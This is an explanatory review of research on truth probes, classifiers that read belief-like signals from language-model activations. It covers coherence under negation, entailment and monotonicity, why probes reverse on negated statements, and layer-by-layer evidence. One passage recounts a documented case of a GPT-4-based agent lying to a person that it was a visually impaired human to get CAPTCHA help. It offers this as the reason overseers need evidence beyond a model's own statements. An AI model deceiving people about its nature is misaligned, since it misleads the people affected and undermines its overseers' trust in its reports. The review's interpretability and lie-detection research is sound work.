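# Do language models' internal belief representations respect entailment, negation and monotonicity?

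## What is a truth probe, and when are its readings coherent?

A truth probe is a small classifier that scores how far a language model treats a statement, such as "Paris is in France", as true. The probe's only input is the model's activations on that statement, which are the numbers the model computes between its input text and its output. A reading is the probe's score for one statement, either as a number between 0 and 1 or, once researchers pick a cut-off, as a label of true or false.

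If such readings are anything like beliefs, they should fit together. Someone confident that the shop is open should not also be confident that it is closed, and no one should think Anna is more likely to own a poodle than a dog. Coherence is the degree to which a set of readings obeys logic and the axioms of probability. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) make coherence one of their conditions for treating something inside a model as belief-like.

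Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes on image-recognition networks, according to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026). In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) later probed for truth by training a small neural network on the activations of two language models. It distinguished true statements from false ones on topics absent from its training, with an average accuracy of 71% or 83%, depending on the model. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) then gave evidence that in large enough models, true and false factual statements separate along a single line in activation space, called a truth direction.

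### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers.

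In each layer of a transformer, the design behind modern language models, an attention step moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small neural network processes each token's vector separately. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, the vector for "bat" may start with features of both sport and animals, and lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the text. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's vector to assign a probability to every possible next token.

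Each layer reads from a running vector at every token position, computes an update, and adds it back to the vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this running vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. A ten-token statement therefore yields 320 vectors, one per token per layer, and a researcher has to choose which of them to feed to the probe.

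Most researchers choose the last token, because information in these models flows only forward. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, illustrate this with the sentence "The earth is round". The vector over "round" has received information from the whole sentence, whereas the vector over "The" contains nothing about later words. If the model computes and stores a judgement about the sentence, the last token is therefore the natural place to look for it.

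To test this, Marks and Tegmark gave Llama-2-13B two city statements marked true or false, then the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada", and asked for its label. They ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true, and saved every residual stream vector from that run. Then they reran the Chicago prompt many times, each time swapping in one saved vector, and measured how far the answer moved from "false" towards "true". Swapping in vectors from three groups changed the answer. The first group probably carried the identity of the city, and the last directly encoded the model's answer. The middle group covered the statement's last word and its full stop. Marks and Tegmark suspected that the model stores the truth of the statement there, and they took their activations from this group.

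The choice of layer is less settled. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) probed every layer of four models and found that no single layer was best. Truth became readable in early layers for simple facts and in much later layers for arithmetic. Many studies still use one fixed layer. *Social Priors* (2026), for instance, fits a single direction to Qwen3-32B and reads it at the last token in layer 49. It also checks that readings move the right way when a claim is negated, which is sensible because early probes often failed on the word "not".

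### From activations to a reading

To build a linear probe, the most common kind, researchers collect statements whose truth they know, run each one through the model, and save one vector h per statement. They usually subtract the average of all these vectors, so that what remains is how each statement differs from the rest. The probe then computes

p = σ(w · h), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w is a list of weights as long as h. The product w · h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the sigmoid function σ maps the sum to a number between 0 and 1. If the vectors had two entries instead of 4,096 and w were (2, −1), a statement with h = (1.5, 1) would have a sum of 2 and a reading of 0.88, and one with h = (−0.5, 1) would have a sum of −2 and a reading of 0.12. Geometrically, w points in the probe's estimate of the truth direction. Moving a statement's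 activations in that direction raises the reading, and moving them at right angles to it leaves the reading unchanged.

The standard way to find w is logistic regression, which adjusts the weights until the readings match the known labels as well as they can. Marks and Tegmark proposed something simpler, the mass-mean probe. It averages the activations of the true statements (μ⁺) and of the false ones (μ⁻), and uses the difference as the direction:

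θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, with p = σ(θ · h).

Their reason was a weakness in logistic regression. Suppose a model encodes truth along one direction and an unrelated feature, such as topic, along another that is not at right angles to it. Logistic regression tilts w to cancel the interference from topic. This helps the probe classify its training statements, but w no longer points along the truth direction. On the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, mass-mean probes generalized to new kinds of statement about as well as the alternatives, but on the 7-billion version they did worse.

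Some truth probes are nonlinear. Azaria and Mitchell's probe was a neural network with three hidden layers, which can detect patterns that no single direction captures.

### Measuring how well a probe separates true from false

Accuracy depends on the choice of cut-off, so researchers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) instead. This is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen false one. Suppose a probe gives two true statements readings of 0.9 and 0.6, and two false ones 0.7 and 0.2. The true statement has the higher reading in three of the four possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC of 0 means that the probe separates true from false statements perfectly but gives every false statement a higher reading than every true one.

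AUROC depends only on how the probabilities rank the cases. The University of Virginia Library's *ROC Curves and AUC for Models Used for Binary Classification* compares two forecasts of which of six houses will flood in a hurricane. One gives the three houses that flood a probability of 0.51 and the three that stay dry 0.49. The other spreads its probabilities from 0.99 down to 0.01. Both have an AUROC of 1 because both rank every house that floods above every house that stays dry.

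Coherence has to be tested separately, because even a probe with a perfect AUROC can be incoherent. A probe that gave every true statement 0.9 and every false one 0.8 would have an AUROC of 1, but its readings for a statement and its negation would always add up to 1.7 rather than 1.

### Three logical demands

**Negation.** Exactly one of the statements "The shop is open" and "The shop is not open" is true, so a probe's readings for them should sum to 1. If one reading is 0.8, the other should be 0.2. A probe that outputs only labels should give the two statements opposite labels.

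Azaria and Mitchell published their probe's readings for a handful of statements, so we can check some for coherence. The probe gave 0.9985 to "Jennifer Aniston is an actress" and 0.0831 to "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress". These sum to 1.08, slightly more than the 1 that coherence requires.

**Entailment.** One statement entails another if the second is true in every situation in which the first is true. "Anna owns a poodle" entails "Anna owns a dog". The second statement is at least as probable as the first, because it is true whenever she owns a poodle and also when she owns only dogs of other breeds. If s entails t, then p(s) should not exceed p(t), though p(t) may be far higher than p(s). *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same inequality to question answering, arguing that a model should not be more confident of answering a two-step question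 correctly than of answering its second step correctly once it has been told the answer to the first.

The Aniston readings do worse here. An actress, in the ordinary sense of the word, is a female person, but "Jennifer Aniston is a female person" scored only 0.6433, against 0.9985 for the statement that she is an actress. Both statements are labelled true, which is consistent, but the scores are incoherent by a wide margin if read as probabilities. The number of violations a researcher finds therefore depends on whether the test uses labels or scores.

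When two statements entail each other, a probe should give them equal readings. Herrmann and Levinstein's example is "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". Azaria and Mitchell's probe gave 0.9883 to "Kevin Durant is a basketball player" and 0.0469 to the same claim with the rare word "basketeer". That gap probably comes from the model's poor representation of the rare word rather than a failure of logic, so a fair test has to avoid such words.

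**Monotonicity.** Many entailments come from replacing one term with a more general or more specific one, a pattern known since Aristotle (Icard and Moss, 2014, *Recent Progress on Monotonicity*). Which replacement preserves truth depends on the rest of the sentence. *The Logical Form of Determiners* gives the example that "some men run" entails "some things run" but not "some tall men run". "No" reverses the direction, so "no man runs" entails "no tall men run" but not "no things run". "Every" allows a more specific subject or a more general predicate, so "every man runs" entails both "every tall man runs" and "every man moves".

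A position in a sentence is an upward-entailing context if replacing the term there with a more general one preserves truth, and a downward-entailing context if replacing it with a more specific one does. Some positions are neither. For example, "Exactly two dogs barked" doesn't entail that exactly two animals barked or that exactly two poodles barked.

For a probe, this means that the same swap should move readings in different directions in different sentences. Replacing "dog" with "poodle" in "Anna owns a dog" should lower the reading or leave it unchanged. Replacing "dogs" with "poodles" in "No dogs may enter the café" should raise it or leave it unchanged. A classifier that responded only to how specific the nouns are would move both readings the same way and fail one of the two tests. This requirement is a special case of the entailment requirement, but it is useful in practice because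 researchers can generate thousands of test pairs, using a set of rules called the monotonicity calculus to work out the direction from each sentence's structure.

We can check all three demands without knowing which statements are true. As Herrmann and Levinstein point out, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but it must be one or the other, so a probe's readings for the two claims should add up to 1. However, a useless probe can also meet all three demands, for example by returning 0.5 for every statement.

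### Output, representation and probe

An overseer cannot always rely on a model's statements to learn what it takes to be true. Marks and Tegmark cite a case that OpenAI documented in 2023, in which an agent built on GPT-4 sought help with a CAPTCHA by telling a person that it was a human with impaired vision. Its private notes read, "I should not reveal that I am a robot." Asking such a model what it believes does not settle the matter. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a model would probably produce whatever reply its training favours, without consulting its internal state. Internal readings would give the overseer evidence that does not depend on what the model says.

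A model's outputs can differ from what its activations encode, even without deception. Azaria and Mitchell gave OPT-6.7b, an early open model, a few labelled examples and asked it to judge whether further statements were true. It did little better than chance, with accuracy of 56% or less, while their probe on the same model's activations averaged 71%. Part of that gap was due to the model's weakness. GPT-4, asked directly, correctly labelled 84.4% of a separate set of statements that OPT-6.7b had written.

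A probe can classify statements accurately without having found the feature that the model uses. Marks and Tegmark trained a logistic regression probe and a mass-mean probe on the same statements about cities, and the two were similarly accurate on statements about Spanish vocabulary. They then shifted Llama-2-13B's activations on false vocabulary statements along each probe's direction to see whether the model would label the statements true. Shifting along the logistic regression direction closed 13% of the gap between the model's answers on false and true statements, while shifting along the mass-mean direction closed 77%.

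A probe might also be picking up surface wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested for that by training classifiers on the text alone. These classifiers scored close to chance on most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, so wording is unlikely to explain most of the probes' success. The probes could still be detecting a subtler property that correlates with truth, such as being commonly believed. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" using their simple, uncontroversial statements.

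A violation can therefore come from the model or from the probe. If a probe classifies both "The shop is open" and "The shop is not open" as true, the model may have no consistent representation of whether the shop is open, or it may have one while the probe is measuring something else, such as how strongly the words "shop" and "open" are associated.

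## Do truth probes still work when a statement is negated?

A truth probe trained only on affirmative statements often fails on negated ones. In several models, it even scores false negations, such as "Paris is not in France", higher than true ones. Probes trained on both kinds of statement usually do much better. Researchers disagree about why the affirmative-only probes fail, including whether the problem lies in the probe or the model.

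### The 2023 failures

To test whether Azaria and Mitchell's probes had detected truth, Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt them on LLaMA 30b, an early Meta model with 33 billion parameters and 60 layers. They trained neural-network probes on activations from layers 52, 56 and 60, kept the best of ten for each dataset and layer, and tested each one on a topic absent from its training data. The probes did well on affirmative statements, with accuracy ranging from 0.69 on chemical elements to 0.97 on capital cities, a topic that overlapped heavily with one of the training sets.

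Levinstein and Herrmann then negated statements from two of the topics. NegFacts contains negated statements from a set of scientific facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". NegCompanies contains 550 negated statements about companies. About half the statements in each set are true, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.5.

| Topic and layer | Affirmative statements | Negated statements, no negations in training | Negated statements, some negations in training |
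|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, layer 52 | 0.810 | 0.373 | 0.601 |
| Facts, layer 56 | 0.821 | 0.373 | 0.568 |
| Facts, layer 60 | 0.826 | 0.408 | 0.526 |
| Companies, layer 52 | 0.742 | 0.431 | 0.596 |
| Companies, layer 56 | 0.766 | 0.460 | 0.629 |
| Companies, layer 60 | 0.722 | 0.555 | 0.567 |

Probes trained only on affirmative statements scored between 0.37 and 0.41 on NegFacts and did worse than chance in five of the six cases overall.

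Accuracy below chance is more informative than accuracy at chance. A probe that scores 0.5 on negated statements may have picked up nothing about them. It might label them all false, as a detector of "true and contains no negation" would. Levinstein and Herrmann suggest this as one of the features the probes may have found. But the outputs of a probe that scores 0.37 do carry information about which negations are true, with the wrong sign. Reversing every label would raise its accuracy to 0.63. A badly placed cut-off can't explain such a score, because the worst it can do to a probe that ranks statements correctly is to give them all the same label, which yields 0.5.

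A probe that ignored the word "not" would classify "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" the same way as "The earth orbits the sun". Its accuracy on negations would be one minus its accuracy on affirmatives, or about 0.18 for the scientific facts. The measured accuracies lie between that and chance, so the probes probably responded to "not" a little, but far too weakly to classify negations correctly.

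We can also work out roughly how many violations this implies. A probe gives a statement and its negation opposite labels only if it gets both right or both wrong. At layer 56 it got 82% of the affirmative facts right but only 37% of the negated ones. It must therefore have been right about exactly one member of at least 45% of the contrast pairs, and given both members of those pairs the same label. (This assumes that its accuracy on all the facts also holds for the ones that Levinstein and Herrmann negated.)

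In a second experiment, Levinstein and Herrmann trained the probes on all the affirmative datasets and the 550 negated statements about companies, then tested them on NegFacts. The affirmative datasets included the un-negated versions of the test statements. Accuracy rose only to between 0.53 and 0.60. They concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not elsewhere.

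The second experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. The affirmative datasets contain about 16,000 statements, so negations made up only about 3% of the training data, and a probe could get them wrong and still fit the data well. Including the original statements may even have reduced accuracy on their negations, since a probe that had memorized "The earth orbits the sun" as true might be more likely to classify its negation as true too.

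### Training on statements and their opposites

Marks and Tegmark used a more balanced training set that paired each statement about a city, such as "The city of Paris is in France", with its negation. Probes trained on both versions were more accurate across the other datasets than probes trained on the affirmative versions alone. Most of the gain came from negated statements on a different topic, such as "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'". On these, a mass-mean probe trained on both kinds of city statement reached an accuracy of 0.96 in Llama-2-13B and 0.99 in Llama-2-70B. *How High Is 0.6?* trained classifiers on the text alone, and they scored 0.50 on the same test, so wording doesn't explain the probe's success.

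Probes can fail on opposites even without the word "not". Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and tested them on the same kind of statement with "smaller". The mass-mean probe labelled 7% of the "smaller" statements correctly in Llama-2-13B and 55% in Llama-2-70B. When the training data included both "larger" and "smaller" statements, the probe labelled 97% of affirmative Spanish statements correctly in both models, although those statements aren't about numbers.

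Marks and Tegmark suggest that some features, such as how closely two terms are associated, correlate with truth in one set of statements and with falsehood in the set of opposite statements. Such a feature doesn't help a probe trained on both sets distinguish true statements from false ones.

But adding opposites didn't always bring the probe closer to the direction the model uses. Marks and Tegmark repeated the experiment in which they shifted Llama-2-13B's activations to make it label false Spanish statements true. When the probe's training data included negated city statements, the shift closed 85% of the gap between the model's answers on false and true statements, up from 77% without them. When the training data consisted of number statements, adding the "smaller" set cut the effect from 71% to 26%, even though it made the probe more accurate on the Spanish statements. Marks and Tegmark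 found this surprising and didn't explain it.

### Do stronger models give better readings?

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that the failures come mainly from the model. They tested eight models from Meta's Llama family. From roughly least to most capable, these were Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, each in its original version and a version fine-tuned to follow instructions or hold conversations. The statements covered animal classes, cities, chemical symbols, scientific facts, inventors and Spanish translations.

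For each topic, they trained four types of probe on affirmative statements and tested them on the negations. The probes were logistic regression, the mass-mean probe, a neural network like Azaria and Mitchell's, and a linear support vector machine, which finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between true and false statements. They probed each model at the single layer where true and false statements lay furthest apart relative to the spread within each group.

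The results improved with the model:

| Model | Topics on which probes transferred to negations |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, both versions | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, both versions | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, both versions | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, original version | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

From the chat version of Llama-2-13B upwards, the type of probe made almost no difference. Size alone can't explain the pattern, because Llama-3.1-8B did far better than Llama-2-7B, which is nearly as large. Mistral-7B, from another company, also scored close to Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B.

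However, Bao and colleagues set a low bar for success. They counted a probe as transferring to a topic if its AUROC on the negated statements exceeded 0.5, so 0.51 counts the same as a perfect 1.0. Likewise, a failure could be a score just below 0.5 or a complete reversal. The counts show that stronger models more often gave readings with the right sign, but not that the readings were accurate enough to use.

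A probe with an AUROC of 1.0 on negated statements could still violate negation consistency, because AUROC compares negated statements only with one another, not with their affirmative versions.

The probes were also trained and tested on the same facts, with only the word "not" changed. In *How High Is 0.6?*, a text-only classifier built from small decision trees and trained on affirmative city statements labelled only 35% of the negated versions correctly. It had memorized pairs of cities and countries, and negation had flipped every label. A linear classifier stayed near chance, at 47%, so flexible probes such as neural networks are probably more prone to this error. Memorization could explain some of the failures that Bao and colleagues counted, but not the result of Levinstein and Herrmann's first experiment, in which the test topic was absent from training.

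The trend with capability also has an exception. Marks and Tegmark trained mass-mean probes on affirmative city statements alone. The probes labelled 75% of the negated statements correctly in Llama-2-13B but only 37% in the larger Llama-2-70B.

Bao and colleagues also checked whether their probes could separate true from false statements by themselves. They replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers, trained the four probes on 70% of a set of statements such as "The salmon is a fish", and tested them on the rest. The AUROC was 0.50 for logistic regression and for the support vector machine, 0.52 for the neural network and 0.58 for the mass-mean probe. With the model's real weights, all four had an AUROC of 1.0.

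The control experiment therefore shows that the separation depends on something the model learned in training and isn't an artefact of the probes. But the model could have learned to represent either whether a statement is true or merely which terms belong together, and a probe could score 1.0 on affirmative statements by detecting either one.

### Is the probe or the model at fault?

Levinstein and Herrmann think the probes fail on negated statements because they learned something other than truth. Bao and colleagues reply that simple probes find a distinct truth direction whenever a model has one, and that weaker models don't have one that works for both affirmative and negated statements.

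The two explanations overlap, because if a model has no feature that tracks truth in both affirmative and negated statements, every probe on it will have to learn something else. They differ if the model has such a feature. On Levinstein and Herrmann's account, a probe trained on a narrow set of statements could still miss it, whereas Bao and colleagues would expect the probe to find it.

One way to tell whether a failure on negated statements comes from the probe or the model is to keep the model fixed and change the probe's training data. Suppose a probe trained only on affirmative statements gets negations backwards, but a single linear probe trained on both kinds ranks true statements above false ones within each kind. Then the model has a usable truth direction that the first probe missed. If no such probe exists at any layer, the failure more likely comes from the model.

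Training a probe only on negated statements would not be a good enough test. When every statement contains "not", a probe can succeed by detecting whether the city and the country belong together and giving the opposite label. A linear probe can't handle both affirmative and negated statements this way, because the association between city and country would need a positive weight for affirmatives and a negative weight for negations.

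Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, ran a similar test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba. He wrote each fact in four forms (affirmative and negated, true and false). A direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmatives and 0.079 on negations, an almost complete reversal. Memorized facts can't explain the reversal, because the test facts were held out of the probe's training. A direction that combined the affirmative and negated truth directions scored 0.954 on the same negations. In this model, the affirmative-only probe seems to have missed a better available direction, which favours Levinstein and Herrmann's explanation.

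The choice of layer can produce the same failure. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on affirmative city statements at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The probes classified other affirmative statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. On negations, their AUROC was close to 0 from layers 4 to 10 but high from the middle layers on. A researcher who tested only layer 8 would therefore conclude that the model has no consistent truth direction, although testing layer 20 would lead to the opposite conclusion.

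Bao and colleagues read the same model at layer 13, just past the layers where the readings reverse, so their score of four topics out of six may depend partly on that choice of layer. Poulis and colleagues also found strong transfer among simple factual tasks, including negation, in three other models, the smallest of which has only about two billion parameters. A model evidently doesn't need to be large to have a truth direction that still works on negated statements. But reading too early a layer can't explain the failures on LLaMA 30b, because Levinstein and Herrmann used some of its last layers.

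The best evidence for Bao and colleagues comes from an experiment that kept the probe's training fixed and changed the model. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, studied OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, whose developers released copies from successive stages of training. He asked each model whether a statement about a city was true, and took the activations at the end of the prompt, just before the answer. At each stage he trained a new probe on affirmative statements and tested it on negated ones. He reports the results as d′, a measure that is 0 at chance and negative when the ranking is reversed. Converted to AUROC, they are:

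| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on example conversations |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.16 | 0.98 |

The method and the statements were the same at both stages, so the change must have come from the fine-tuning. Laubrock thinks that before fine-tuning, the probe's direction encoded whether the city and country belong together and ignored the negation. Bao and colleagues therefore seem to be right that truth is much easier to find in some models than in others with a probe trained only on affirmative statements. But the improvement came from training the same model further, without making it larger, and it was far from complete in OLMo 2.

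Laubrock also trained probes on negated statements alone. These probes separated true from false perfectly in all six base models he tested, which ranged from 4 to 12 billion parameters and included the two where the affirmative-only probe was reversed. He takes this as evidence that the models had combined the fact with the negation. He may be right, but the probes could also have detected the association between city and country and reversed the label. The result therefore doesn't show that one direction works for both affirmative and negated statements.

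A larger model provides clearer evidence of such a direction. *Social Priors* fitted its single direction for Qwen3-32B to four sets of 354 statements, covering cities, Spanish translations and the negations of both. The AUROC was 1.0 within the affirmative statements and within the negated ones, which no linear probe could achieve by detecting association alone.

Each explanation is therefore right about some models. Probes trained only on affirmative statements can miss a truth direction that exists, and fine-tuning can make one easier to find. For LLaMA 30b, where the dispute began, the evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right. Levinstein and Herrmann's second experiment came closest to testing this, but it included too few negations to show whether a better-trained probe would have succeeded.

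## Why can a truth direction reverse under negation?

A truth probe trained on affirmative statements can score false negated statements above true ones if the model's activations contain two truth-related directions, one of which changes sign when the statement contains "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) gave this explanation in *Truth is Universal* after finding two such directions in Llama and Gemma models. If they are right, a probe should reverse in some conditions and work in others, which can be tested on other models.

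### Two directions, one of which flips

Along Bürger and colleagues' general direction, t_G, true statements lie at one end and false ones at the other, whether or not they contain a negation. Along their polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, true affirmative statements lie at the same end as false negated ones.

Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The activation vector is then approximately

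a = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P.

Here μ is an average that doesn't depend on whether the statement is true. Once a researcher subtracts it, four kinds of statement remain:

| Statement | τ | p | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | t_G + t_P |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | +1 | −t_G − t_P |
| Paris is not in Australia | +1 | −1 | t_G − t_P |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | −t_G + t_P |

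The product τ·p is +1 for both statements about France and −1 for both statements about Australia. A statement's position along t_P therefore depends on whether the claim would be true without the "not", regardless of whether the "not" is present.

Several features could behave like this. Marks and Tegmark suggested one, the close association between two terms. Another is the probability of the text. In Llama-2-70B, they found that the log probability of a city statement correlated with its truth at 0.85 for affirmative statements but −0.63 for negated ones. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model still gives "France" a higher probability than any other country.

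A mass-mean probe trained only on affirmative statements points along t_G + t_P, because the true statements average t_G + t_P and the false ones −t_G − t_P. No other training method could separate t_G from t_P using these statements, because p is always +1 and the two directions always occur together. Vicidomini found that a single direction was enough for affirmative statements in Qwen2.5-1.5B. It had an AUROC of 0.938 on 45 pairs of familiar facts, and adding a second direction gave 0.931.

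The probe's score for a true negated statement is

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²,

where |t_G| and |t_P| are the lengths of the two vectors. A false negated statement gets the same score with the opposite sign. If t_G is longer, the probe ranks negated statements correctly. If t_P is longer, it ranks them backwards, and if the lengths are equal, it can't separate them at all. The angle between t_G and t_P makes no difference to this result, because the two cross terms cancel.

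For a numerical example, put t_G and t_P at right angles. If t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2), the probe is (1, 2). If t_G = (2, 0) and t_P = (0, 1), the probe is (2, 1). Passing the scores through the sigmoid function gives these readings:

| Statement | Score and reading, lengths 1 and 2 | Score and reading, lengths 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 5, 0.99 | 5, 0.99 |
| Paris is in Australia | −5, 0.01 | −5, 0.01 |
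| Paris is not in Australia | −3, 0.05 | 3, 0.95 |
| Paris is not in France | 3, 0.95 | −3, 0.05 |

The two probes give identical readings on affirmative statements, so a test on those statements alone could not distinguish them. The first probe misclassifies every negated statement, while the second classifies them all correctly. The readings for "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" sum to 1.95 for the first probe and 1.04 for the second. The second probe is still slightly incoherent, with a sum above 1, because t_P makes its scores more extreme on affirmative statements than on negated ones.

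### Training on both kinds of statement

If half the training statements are negated, the t_P terms cancel. The true statements average t_G, the midpoint of t_G + t_P and t_G − t_P, and the false ones average −t_G, so a mass-mean probe points along t_G.

When t_G and t_P are at right angles, this probe gives every true statement a score of |t_G|² and every false one a score of −|t_G|². A statement and its negation then get opposite scores, and since σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1, their readings sum to 1. At any other angle, part of t_P lies along t_G and the readings no longer sum to 1.

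A few negations are not enough. If a fraction q of the training statements is affirmative, and each kind is half true and half false, the probe points along

t_G + (2q − 1)·t_P.

In Levinstein and Herrmann's second experiment, about 3% of the training statements were negations, so q is 0.97 and a mass-mean probe would keep 94% of t_P. If t_P is twice as long as t_G and at right angles to it, the probe ranks negations correctly only if more than 37.5% of the training statements are negated. These figures are only a rough guide to Levinstein and Herrmann's results, because their probes were neural networks, which don't simply average the training statements.

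Bürger and colleagues built a probe on this analysis and called it Training of Truth and Polarity Direction (TTPD). Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) adapted it in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*. The method has four steps:

1. Centre the activations by subtracting their average.
2. Fit the general truth direction by least squares, which finds the vectors that best reproduce the activations from the labels.
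3. Use logistic regression to find a direction that predicts whether a statement is affirmative or negated.
4. Project each statement onto the directions from steps 2 and 3, and train a second logistic regression on the two resulting numbers.

The direction in step 3 separates negated statements from affirmative ones, which t_P can't do. This helps because the word "not" may shift the activations of true and false statements alike. If part of that shift lies along t_G, all negated statements will score too high or too low. The last step can correct for this by using a different cut-off for negated statements. Bürger and colleagues report that TTPD, which was trained on short, simple statements, also detected lies in more realistic scenarios with about 94% accuracy.

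The model behind TTPD allows only two values of τ, so it cannot represent a statement that is neither true nor false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested probes on statements about invented places, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Soldovadago", and added a calibration step to TTPD so that it could abstain on them.

### Tests on other models

Vicidomini measured the truth direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B separately for affirmative statements (t_A) and negated ones (t_N). In Bürger and colleagues' account, t_A points along t_G + t_P and t_N points along t_G − t_P, so adding them gives t_G and subtracting them gives t_P.

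The cosine of the angle between t_A and t_N was −0.415, on a scale from 1 (same direction) to −1 (opposite directions). If t_G and t_P are at right angles, t_P is therefore about 1.6 times as long as t_G. The account then predicts that a probe trained on affirmative statements will rank negated ones backwards, and that t_G will rank them correctly. Vicidomini's results match both predictions, since he found a near-complete reversal and his combined direction succeeded.

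Vicidomini also looked for t_P without using labels for which statements were negated. He took the difference in activations between the true and false members of each pair, mixing affirmative and negated pairs, and computed the direction that accounted for most of the variation. This direction had a cosine of 0.959 with t_P but only 0.157 with t_G, which is the expected result if t_P is longer than t_G. The result is good evidence that t_P is a real and prominent feature of this model's activations, but Vicidomini ran the polarity test on only one of the 14 models he studied.

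In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) found a similar structure in Llama-2-7B. They wrote four versions of each city statement, with the right or wrong country and with or without "not", and searched for the directions that best captured the contrasts between them. On held-out statements, the first direction separated true from false. The second separated statements by whether the un-negated claim was true, as t_P should. The third separated affirmative from negated statements, as the direction in TTPD's third step does.

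Schouten and Bloem describe the three directions as orthogonal, but their method can only return orthogonal directions. Their result therefore confirms that the three kinds of information are present, but not that the model represents them orthogonally. This matters for coherence, because a probe along t_G gives readings that sum to 1 only if t_P is orthogonal to t_G.

### The balance shifts from layer to layer

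All of these measurements came from one or two layers per model. Poulis and colleagues measured t_G and t_P across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to find out why their affirmative-trained probes reversed in layers 4 to 10 and then recovered. They calculated how much of the truth-related variance in the activations each direction explained:

| Layer | Share explained by t_P | Share explained by t_G |
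|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.38 | about 0.10 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 |

By layer 16, t_G explained more than t_P, whose share was falling.

These figures fit the formula well. If the shares are proportional to squared length, t_P is almost twice as long as t_G at layer 7, as in the first numerical example. A probe trained on affirmative statements should therefore reverse there, and it did. At layer 12 the two directions are equally long, so a mass-mean probe should be near chance. In later layers t_G is longer, which explains the recovery.

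Layer 12 is also the layer Bürger and colleagues analysed. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transitional stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of truth directions. In their view, the early layers haven't yet computed whether the statement is true, and t_G has separated from t_P by the later layers.

The early probes probably detect whether the city and country belong together, before the model has combined that information with the word "not". The description of these probes as capturing "sentence polarity" is misleading, because a probe trained only on affirmative statements has no negated examples from which to learn polarity.

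Marks and Tegmark had already seen the same progression in Llama-2-13B but had not explained it this way. In early layers, the direction separating true from false city statements was opposite to the direction for their negations. The two directions then became perpendicular, and in later layers they aligned. Under Bürger and colleagues' account, t_G + t_P and t_G − t_P should change like this as t_P shrinks relative to t_G.

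A similar change occurred between models of different sizes for "larger than" and "smaller than", which are opposites that don't involve "not". True and false statements with these phrases separated along opposite directions in Llama-2-13B but along a shared direction in Llama-2-70B.

Poulis and colleagues are therefore probably right that a plane with two equally strong directions is typical of certain layers rather than of the whole model. The progression may be common, since it appears in two generations of Llama. But the evidence is still thin, because Poulis and colleagues report the variance shares for only one model, and even at layer 12 the two directions together explain only about two-thirds of the truth-related variance.

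Someone building a probe can avoid the reversal by reading a later layer or by including enough negated statements in the training data. The second method is safer when the right layer is unknown, but it works only if t_G is strong enough to detect, which it may not be in the earliest layers.

### Asking the model to judge the statement

The truth direction also depends on what the model is doing with the statement. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France.", with the same statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". They trained a probe on the final token for each format.

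The two probes' directions were almost at right angles for affirmative and negated city statements. Probes trained on bare statements also lost much of their accuracy at certain layers when Poulis and colleagues tested them on the prompted versions. By contrast, different wordings of the request to judge a statement produced very similar directions.

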